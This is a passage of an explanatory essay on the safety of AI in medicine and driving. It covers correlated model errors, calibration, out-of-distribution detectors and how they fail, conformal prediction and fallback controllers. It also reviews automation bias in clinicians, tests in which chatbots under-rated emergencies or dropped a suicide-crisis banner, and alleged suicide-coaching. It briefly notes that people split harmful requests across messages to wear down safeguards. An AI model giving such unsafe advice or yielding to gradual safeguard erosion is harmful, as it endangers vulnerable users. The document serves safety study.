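Choosing models for their differences seems to help somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though on one the reduction was only 0.2 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on a very difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam. The diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 on that test, because they more often failed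 to reach a majority. In a hospital, that could be an acceptable result if a doctor then answers the questions left without a majority.

### A model's confidence in its own answers

If a backup shares the model's errors, the model's own confidence might at least indicate when to distrust it. For a calibrated model,

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. According to the National Academies committee, developers need comparatively little extra data to calibrate a model, but that data must closely resemble what the model will encounter in use. Such data is hard to get for unfamiliar situations, where a warning would be most useful.

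Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a program that gives every patient a 5% risk of sepsis is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide whom to treat.

Wind and colleagues tested how well confidence identifies dangerous mistakes. They asked 34 models the radiology questions repeatedly and measured confidence by how consistently each model chose the same option. Without reference material, the models averaged 95% confidence on correct answers and 88% on errors that could seriously harm a patient. These errors made up 12% of all answers, and about two thirds of the errors had at least 80% confidence. A hospital that asked doctors to check only answers below 80% confidence would therefore miss most of the dangerous ones.

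Good evidence helped the models more than extra computation did. When they received a short explanation written by a clinician who knew the right answer, confident dangerous errors fell from 8.0% of answers to 1.6%. No hospital could supply such explanations for real cases. In a more realistic test, an AI system searched a radiology reference site and wrote a report for the models. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%, but confident dangerous errors stayed at 8.0%. The study used questions without images and models that can run on local computers, so its results may not apply to the strongest systems.

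Even an imperfect estimate of uncertainty is useful when caution has little downside. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car can slow down, look again from closer, and give the object plenty of room if it might move. This works only if the system reports low confidence, and a network can report high confidence in a wrong answer when it encounters something unlike its training data.

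### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs unlike the training data. A typical detector measures how far a new input is from the training examples, often using the network's internal representation of it, and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, explains that engineers need such indirect measures because the right answers are often unavailable while a system is in use. Without those answers, they cannot count the system's errors, so they watch for changes in its inputs and outputs.

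The National Academies committee describes a basic weakness of detectors that rely on the network's internal description of a scene. They can fail along with the network, because training teaches it only the features it needs for its task. If a network learns to tell trucks from cars by height and length, for example, its internal description of a truck with steel pipes sticking out behind the trailer may be almost the same as that of an ordinary truck. The detector will then find nothing unusual about it.

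Testing a detector is difficult too. Developers can hold back some unusual objects and see whether the detector notices them, but the result applies only if future surprises resemble those objects. The committee points out that nobody can check this before the system is in use. Developers also have good reason to train on any unusual examples they find, which makes those examples familiar to the system.

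False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of ordinary images. It would raise more than 500 false alarms for each correct one. Raising the detector's threshold to cut false alarms to 0.1% of ordinary images would still leave 36 an hour in a car that checks ten images a second, and the detector would miss more unfamiliar images. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds, but that delays the response.

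### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a guarantee. The model gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose developers want the set to be wrong at most a share $\alpha$ of the time. They take $n$ labelled cases that they did not use in training and score each by how little probability the model gave to the correct answer:

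$$s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

They sort the scores and let $q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. For a new patient with measurements $x$, the set contains every diagnosis $y$ whose score is no higher than $q$:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q \,\}$$

The guarantee, called coverage, is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 labelled cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If $q$ is 0.8, the set contains every diagnosis to which the model gives at least a 20% chance. If the model gives a patient a 60% chance of stroke, 30% of migraine and 10% of a seizure, the set is stroke and migraine.

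If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than $q$, so the set contains the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce large sets that help a doctor less.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are ordinary cases and 100 are transplant recipients, whose infections look different. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 855 of the ordinary patients and 45 of the transplant recipients, overall coverage is 90%, but it is 95% for the ordinary patients and 45% for the transplant recipients. Average coverage can also be high for a system that never detects a rare disease. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a system that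 always answers "no sepsis" has 95% coverage.

Developers can fix this by calculating a separate $q$ for each group or disease. They have to know which groups matter and have enough labelled cases from each. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 cases per group, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the set must then contain every possible diagnosis. The proof also assumes that new patients come from the same population as the labelled ones, so distribution shift can break the guarantee without warning.

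### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs the system while a simple, verified controller waits in reserve. A decision module switches to the simple controller whenever the system approaches the edge of its safe range, so this approach does not depend on the learned component's confidence. According to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, aerospace engineers have since used the idea in flight control and spacecraft.

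Suppose a learned program flies an aircraft that must stay above a minimum height $h_{\min}$. The aircraft is descending at speed $v$, the switch takes $t$ seconds, and the reserve controller can pull out of the descent with upward acceleration $a$. The decision module must switch while

$$h - h_{\min} \ge v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 metres per second, with a one-second delay and an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 50 + 250 = 300 metres. Engineers must also allow for the learned program steepening the descent during the delay. Beyond that, they don't need to know how the program works or what it might do, because the reserve controller takes over in time regardless. They can verify the rule and the reserve controller much as they would verify the infusion pump's dose limit.

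This suits flight because instruments measure height and speed directly. The same formula gives the distance a car needs to stop, but the monitor also needs the distance to the nearest pedestrian. If a camera and a learned detector supply that distance, the monitor depends on the component it is meant to check. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor calculates that the road ahead is clear.

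A separate radar or laser sensor can do better, because the car can brake for any solid object in its path without identifying it. But the car must then avoid braking hard for steam or a drifting plastic bag, and Uber's concern about false alarms was one reason its test car in Tempe waited before braking. A car also has no fallback that is always safe. An aircraft with enough altitude can level off, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger.

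A backup controller works best when it doesn't need the function that failed. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, simulated a line of automated vehicles that used a neural network to read speed-limit signs. A monitor compared the red, green and blue values of each image with those of the training images, and judged the image unreliable if any of the three differed by more than chance would likely explain. The vehicles then switched to a simpler cruise control, which keeps its distance from the vehicle in front and doesn't need the signs. The monitor can still miss an unfamiliar sign with ordinary colours, and the simulation did not test whether the monitor runs fast enough for real driving.

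Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such a system, argue that a learned model should never make the final decision about safety. They say a model's own confidence "shares every blind spot of the model it is judging". That is a good reason to use a separate check wherever one can be based on physics. But no verified program can decide whether a patient has sepsis or whether a shape in the dark is a person, so the final check in such cases is usually a human.

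### People as the last safeguard

A radiologist who checks an AI system's findings is also a redundant safeguard. Suppose the system misses 10% of cancers and the radiologist, working alone, misses 20%. If their errors were independent and the radiologist accepted every cancer the system found, together they would miss 2%. But suppose the radiologist is reassured when the system flags nothing, and misses 60% of the cancers that the system missed. Together they would then miss 6%, which is better than either alone but three times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

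Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that inexperienced readers were the most susceptible.

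*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

| Readers | Rated these scans normal without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
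| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Each figure is based on only 30 readings. Experience may protect against false alarms like these, but the experiment can't show whether it also protects against false reassurance.

Training doctors about AI does not seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested physicians who could choose whether to consult a chatbot. The newsletter AI-Rx, describing what appears to be the same trial, reports that physicians scored 73.3% when the advice contained errors in three of six cases and 84.9% when it contained none. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the average drop on them was about 23 percentage points. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't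 show how the physicians would have done without any.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, finds that explanations, a popular remedy for automation bias, do not consistently reduce it and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to check. This is a serious problem for supervision because the AI is also most likely to need correcting in hard cases.

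### Where people and AI do better together

People can be poor at catching an AI system's errors and still do better with it than without it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that the accuracy of people reading X-rays rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right in more than about 26% of cases. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold would be about 42%. Useful systems are right far more often than that, but this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

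The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. According to Sánchez's review, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without), so the lower workload did not lead to more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

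AI also helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when AI marked suspicious areas during the colonoscopy, and in 40.4% when they worked without it. The gain was mainly in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This is one trial of an old model, but it suggests that supervisors can fail to use a system's correct answers, and that adding a person to a system does not automatically make it more accurate.

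These trials measured average performance, and the AI in them was usually right. They show that having doctors work with AI can be worthwhile, but they provide much less evidence that a doctor will notice when the AI fails in an unusual way. Counting the doctor as an independent safeguard in a safety argument requires that evidence.

### Loss of skill

A human backup can also get worse over time. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had begun using AI routinely in colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that in procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom these doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

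The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so another change, such as in the mix of patients, may explain the decline. Sánchez treats it as a warning sign, not proof. Since the randomised trial found a gain of 14 percentage points with the AI running, a real decline would matter mainly when the AI is unavailable or overlooks something. The doctor would then be less able to compensate than before the hospital bought the AI. Regularly measuring doctors' unassisted performance, as Sánchez recommends, would at least reveal a decline.

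### Taking over a moving car

A radiologist can look at a scan again, but a driver may have only a few seconds to react. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 metres a second, so if a driver who has been reading needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, the car covers 87 metres before it begins to slow. Engineers can allow for this delay at the planned end of a mapped route, where the system can give plenty of warning.

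When a system fails suddenly, it warns the driver only if it detects that something is wrong. A car that has mistaken a pedestrian for a shadow detects no problem and gives no warning, so the detection error also prevents the handover to the driver. Uber's test car in Tempe sounded its alert far too late for anyone to respond.

A driver who watches the road constantly doesn't need a warning. But as the system improves, the driver has to act less often and may stop watching. The Tempe operator had been looking down for much of the trip. Remote assistance removes the need for constant attention, but the car must still detect when it needs help, and the assistant can give the wrong answer, as Waymo's did at the school bus in Austin. A car that can stop safely without human help does not depend on anyone's reaction time, but it still has to detect the problem and find a safe place to stop.

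## Chatbots that give medical and crisis advice

Unlike a radiologist checking an AI system's findings, who has training and a defined job, someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night has to describe the problem, judge the answer and act on it, usually alone. More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026).

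### Life-critical through use

The infusion pump's engineers knew from the start that it would deliver drugs, so they could list the hazards and limit what the pump accepts. A general-purpose language model has no single intended use, and the same model that edits cover letters becomes life-critical when someone types in symptoms. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a dedicated health service, in January 2026 and said it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at New York's Mount Sinai Health System, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that people will realistically use it that way anyway.

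The operational design domain is therefore whatever people choose to write, in any language and any state of mind. Some dangerous messages do not look medical. A person in a manic episode may ask for help with a grand plan without mentioning their health. Nobody can list such hazards in advance the way the pump's team listed keying mistakes and mixed-up units.

The answers vary too. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from the whole conversation so far, then draws one at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. A token with probability $p_i$ at $T = 1$ has the probability

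$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

at other temperatures. Suppose the advice about a severe headache depends on whether it begins with "Call" (70%) or "Rest" (30%). At $T = 1$, three in ten people who send exactly the same message get the advice to rest. At $T = 0.2$, only 1.4% do. But suppose another person words the message differently and the probabilities become 40% and 60%. At $T = 0.2$, the advice to rest then comes up 88% of the time. A low temperature makes a chatbot consistent, but it can make it consistently wrong.

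### Where a conversation loses information

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people rely on a chatbot for medical advice. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios as if they were the patient. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had set the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

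The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without one chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

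On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone but 69% of the time in conversation with participants, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participants' final answers.

The first loss occurred partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Andrew Bean told Riddle that doctors are trained to ask about symptoms a patient would not think to mention. The models also misinterpreted some messages. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

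The second loss came when participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely able to tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones.

Two participants described the same bleed around the brain in similar words and received opposite advice. According to Riddle, one wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" and was told to go to an emergency room. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. That advice might kill the patient, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The researchers do not know why the answers differed. "Worst headache ever" is the textbook phrase for this kind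 of bleed, so the model may have responded to the phrase more than to the symptoms, similar to the shortcuts models take on medical benchmarks.

Tests using exam questions or simulated patients would have missed most of this. On exam questions about the same conditions, models scored above 80% in several cases where fewer than 20% of participants using them succeeded. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and its success in a scenario did not predict how well real people did in it.

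OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may well ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. It is less clear that they would reduce the second, which depends on what people do with a correct suggestion.

### Tests of triage advice

Triage means deciding how soon someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes how researchers at Mount Sinai tested OpenAI's service two days after its launch, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers submitted each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency room immediately.

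The widely reported result is that it under-rated 52% of emergencies. That figure consists of 33 of 64 answers about just two conditions:

| Emergency | Answers that under-rated it |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

Across all six conditions, the share is 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the service misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose. The table does show a systematic failure. ChatGPT Health recognised dramatic emergencies every time, but with asthma it often treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, even when the measurements indicated failing breathing.

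ChatGPT Health's safeguard for suicidal users, a banner with a crisis line, behaved even more oddly. For a patient who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without medical measurements and in none of the 16 that included laboratory results and vital signs, though those results do not make a suicidal person safer. A hazard analysis would be unlikely to list added blood test results as a reason for the safeguard to fail. Across all seven suicide-related scenarios, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 conversations, and it was no more dependable when the risk was higher.

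OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The study's instructions did bar the chatbot from asking clarifying questions and require it to give its verdict as a single letter. The Mount Sinai researchers argue that a system that fails with clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete information patients give.

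Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested part of OpenAI's objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the published cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording and the answer format. The results below are for the four asthma and ketoacidosis descriptions on which the 52% figure is based.

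| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Single-letter verdict | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Single letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The failures behind the 50% were milder than those in the original result, so the figure is weaker confirmation than it looks. On the test's scale, every one of these answers recommended care within 24–48 hours, but the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, they advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe and doubted that the asthma case required an emergency department. In a separate experiment with a different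 asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 answers where it had to choose a letter.

The exact 52% is therefore of little use for judging newer models. But OpenAI's objection is only partly convincing, because a conditional plan protects a patient only if they carry it out, and Bean's participants often failed to take up correct advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment would let the model ask its questions and receive scripted answers before anyone scores its recommendation. OpenAI also told Pulse that it continuously updates the model, so any test result applies to a version that may already have changed, for better or worse.

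*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 cases. The models under-rated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% interval, 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending assessment within 24–48 hours. They often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly, but treated the case as less urgent because there was no active suicidal intent or violence.

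All the other errors overstated the urgency of a case. The models rated 54% of routine cases as more urgent than they were, and models that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more. The models' stated confidence was high for all 23 missed emergencies, so it gave no warning of them. Within four model families, newer versions were not consistently better at recognising emergencies.

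When the researchers sent the same message again, the models nearly always gave the same rating, so random variation was small, at least at the low temperature of 0.2 used here. But another language model wrote the messages, which had a median length of 564 words and included every relevant fact. People in distress rarely write that way. Several of the researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health chatbot.

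### Better results with clinicians

The evidence is more favourable when a trained person supplies the information. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. About half the clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to review their notes during the visit. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could ignore, and red for a safety problem the clinician had to look at before continuing.

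Independent doctors then reviewed records of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Out of every 100 visits, about 5.5 fewer had a diagnostic error and about seven fewer had a treatment error. These effects are large for a model that newer models were already surpassing. The clinics reported no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

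The benefit to patients is less certain. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Since the reviewers worked from clinical records, some of the improvement they found may reflect better note-taking. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda, so an independent replication would be valuable.

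GPT-4o was also one of the models in Bean's study, where it did not help people choose what to do. The surrounding system probably explains the difference. At Penda, a clinician had examined the patient, and the tool was instructed to treat missing vital signs as a reason for a red alert. Penda had also supplied local treatment guidelines and adjusted the threshold for alerts until they no longer overwhelmed clinicians. An earlier version, which clinicians had to open themselves, was used in only about 60% of visits. In effect, Penda gave a general-purpose model a narrow operational design domain and a list of hazards.

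A trial with a newer model also found a modest benefit. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 US doctors to write plans for cases that general practitioners had sent to specialists. The doctors could use GPT-5.4 for some cases, chosen at random. This improved their plans, but they still scored below those of leading models working alone. The doctors often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Plans that included all of its suggestions would have outscored both the plans the doctors wrote and the model's own. The second loss in Bean's study therefore also occurs with doctors and a 2026 model. It is the reverse of automation bias, which leads clinicians to accept wrong advice.

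Wu and colleagues also measured how often a plan could lead to severe harm if someone followed it without further thought. The rate for individual AI systems ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test, which are hard to notice because an incomplete answer can look complete. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice. All the models did worse when doctors changed details of a case that should not have affected the recommendations.

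Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, similarly told Riddle that the tools' advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. This is a strong argument where people cannot see a doctor. But Bean's control group had internet search, and the 2024 models gave no advantage over it. Adam Rodman, a Harvard hospital doctor who worked on the NOHARM study, encourages patients to use chatbots before or after an appointment but discourages using them to triage emergencies. That advice fits the evidence well, since an appointment gives somebody a chance to catch an omission.

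### A million urgent messages

OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million ChatGPT users each week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, Medical Economics reports. An estimated 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

If a million people with a real emergency each sent one message, and the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 5.5% of them, as in the psychiatric test, it would advise 55,000 people to wait too long. With the study's margin of error, the range is 18,000 to 159,000. Even an error rate of 0.1% would leave 1,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take 3,000 representative emergencies without a miss, about seven times as many emergencies as that test included.

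The average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose 50,000 of the million have an asthma attack of a kind that the chatbot misses 88% of the time, while it misses only 1.2% of the other emergencies. The total is still about 55,000 misses, but 44,000 of them are asthma attacks. Because the failure is systematic, asking again in similar words will probably not help these people.

Not all 55,000 would come to harm, since some would go to hospital anyway and others would recover. The chatbot's effect also depends on what people would have done without it. If 8% would have waited too long on their own, the chatbot prevents 25,000 delays, but if only 3% would have, it causes 25,000. None of the triage tests measured this percentage, so their miss rates are not enough to tell whether chatbots save lives or cause more deaths.

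A more cautious chatbot also sends more people to emergency departments unnecessarily. If ten million people with minor complaints write in as well, and it wrongly sends 2% of them there, that makes 200,000 unnecessary visits. Older models give some idea of how common milder errors are. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), Draelos and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o, and found unsafe responses to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions, depending on the model.

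### Long conversations in a crisis

A person in a suicidal crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours or return to it every night. OpenAI stresses that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations with many turns, in which patients answer follow-up questions. Extra turns should help a model find out how urgent a problem is, but they also give its safeguards more opportunities to fail.

Repetition accounts for part of this. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe and failures are independent, the chance that a conversation contains at least one unsafe reply is 0.5% over five replies and 39% over 500.

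The failures are unlikely to be independent, however, because the model calculates each reply from the whole conversation so far. If it once agrees that a user's situation is hopeless, that agreement becomes part of the input for every later reply and can make similar replies more likely. A user's early statement about wanting to die may also end up thousands of words back, among pages of talk about work or music. Distribution shift may add to the problem, because a conversation that has gone on for weeks is an unfamiliar input if developers train and test safe behaviour mostly on short exchanges.

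*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this build-up of risk safety drift and argues that tests of single messages cannot detect it, because each reply can look acceptable while the conversation as a whole becomes dangerous. Its evidence comes largely from people who deliberately split a harmful request across many innocent-looking messages. Suicidal users are not usually trying to defeat the safeguards, so those results may not apply directly to them, and the paper does not measure how fast safeguards weaken in a crisis. The same drift is still plausible there, since a model responds to the text it is given whether or not the writer meant to steer it.

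Chatbots with a memory can carry the problem into new conversations. If a system stores a user's belief that their family would be better off without them, it may later retrieve that belief as an ordinary fact about the user. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend judging safety over whole conversations and setting conditions for when to pass a conversation to a human reviewer or stop updating the memory. With a million users a week showing signs of suicidal planning, human review would need a large staff, and an even larger one if the monitor raised many false alarms.

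Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test whether models revise their judgement as a conversation develops, and the Mount Sinai researchers started a new conversation for every case. OpenAI is right that such tests leave out most of what happens in real use, but for suicidal users, what they leave out may be the most dangerous part.

### The lawsuits

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on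 industry-wide rules. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen other suits, and Healthcare Brew reports that one alleges ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach".

The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations. The triage tests make it credible that a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice, but they cannot show that it did so in a particular case or that the advice caused a death. To establish those things, a court would need the full conversation, the model version used, and evidence of what the person would otherwise have done.

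## How engineers and regulators decide that a system may be used

Engineers and regulators have to decide whether a system may be used before anyone is hurt, whereas a court judges it afterwards. They must do so even though nobody can list everything a learned system will encounter or test it long enough to measure its rarest failures. Engineers write a safety case, which sets out their reasons for trusting the system. Regulators decide how much of that reasoning they need to see and what they will accept in place of the rest.

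### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false, evidence as something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and an argument as an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Reviewers then look for doubts that would defeat the argument.

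Companies rarely publish a full safety case, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake that runs in a simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage", which includes a second network, rejects images unlike the training data. The car brakes if the first network finds a pedestrian and the safety cage does not reject the image. The researchers chose an easy operational design domain, a country road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

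A fragment of the case, slightly condensed, looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector recognises pedestrians well enough for the car to brake whenever it is about to hit one. |
| Argument | The claim holds if the detector keeps to set error limits on images that played no part in training and that cover the whole domain. It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and raise at most one false alarm per 1,000 images within 80 metres. |
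| Evidence | On the simulated test images, it missed 3.2% and raised 0.15 false alarms per 1,000 images. In 50 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, the car braked every time. |
| Doubt | The averages may hide people whom the detector often misses, and the images may leave out people whom the car will meet. |

The 7% limit applies to single images, and the camera supplies ten a second, so one miss delays braking by only about a tenth of a second. Several misses close together are more dangerous, so another requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian no more than once. But when Borg and colleagues report the results, they apply a threshold of 97%. The detector achieved 97.7%, which meets that threshold but not the 99% in the requirement.

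The test results also justify the doubt about averages. Within 50 metres, the network alone missed 165 pedestrians, and adding the safety cage raised this to 2,927. In return, false alarms within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23. Nearly all the extra misses were men. Across all distances, the cage raised the number of missed men from 54 to 2,600 and the number of missed women only from 74 to 87, although the test had about as many images of men as of women. This may be because a male figure in the test images looked unlike those in the training images, so the cage rejected him. The detector also missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians, three times the general limit, yet Borg and colleagues concluded that it met all its requirements.

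The case also has gaps. Its requirements cover only upright people, so the claim could be true even if the car fails to brake for someone lying in the road. The detector had to reject only simple shapes, such as cones and spheres, and Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data is especially weak for such negative examples. By the rule of three, 50 drives without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, even if the drives were a random sample of what the car would meet.

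A safety case lets an outsider find these doubts, though it does not remove them. Nobody could have noticed the changed limit or the missed men from an overall accuracy figure alone.

### What the standards ask for

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, in which engineers set the scope, write safety requirements for the model, prepare the data, train the model, verify it, and test it inside the larger system. Each stage ends with a written argument. Following the method for SMIRK produced 34 items of documentation and evidence, even though SMIRK's domain is small.

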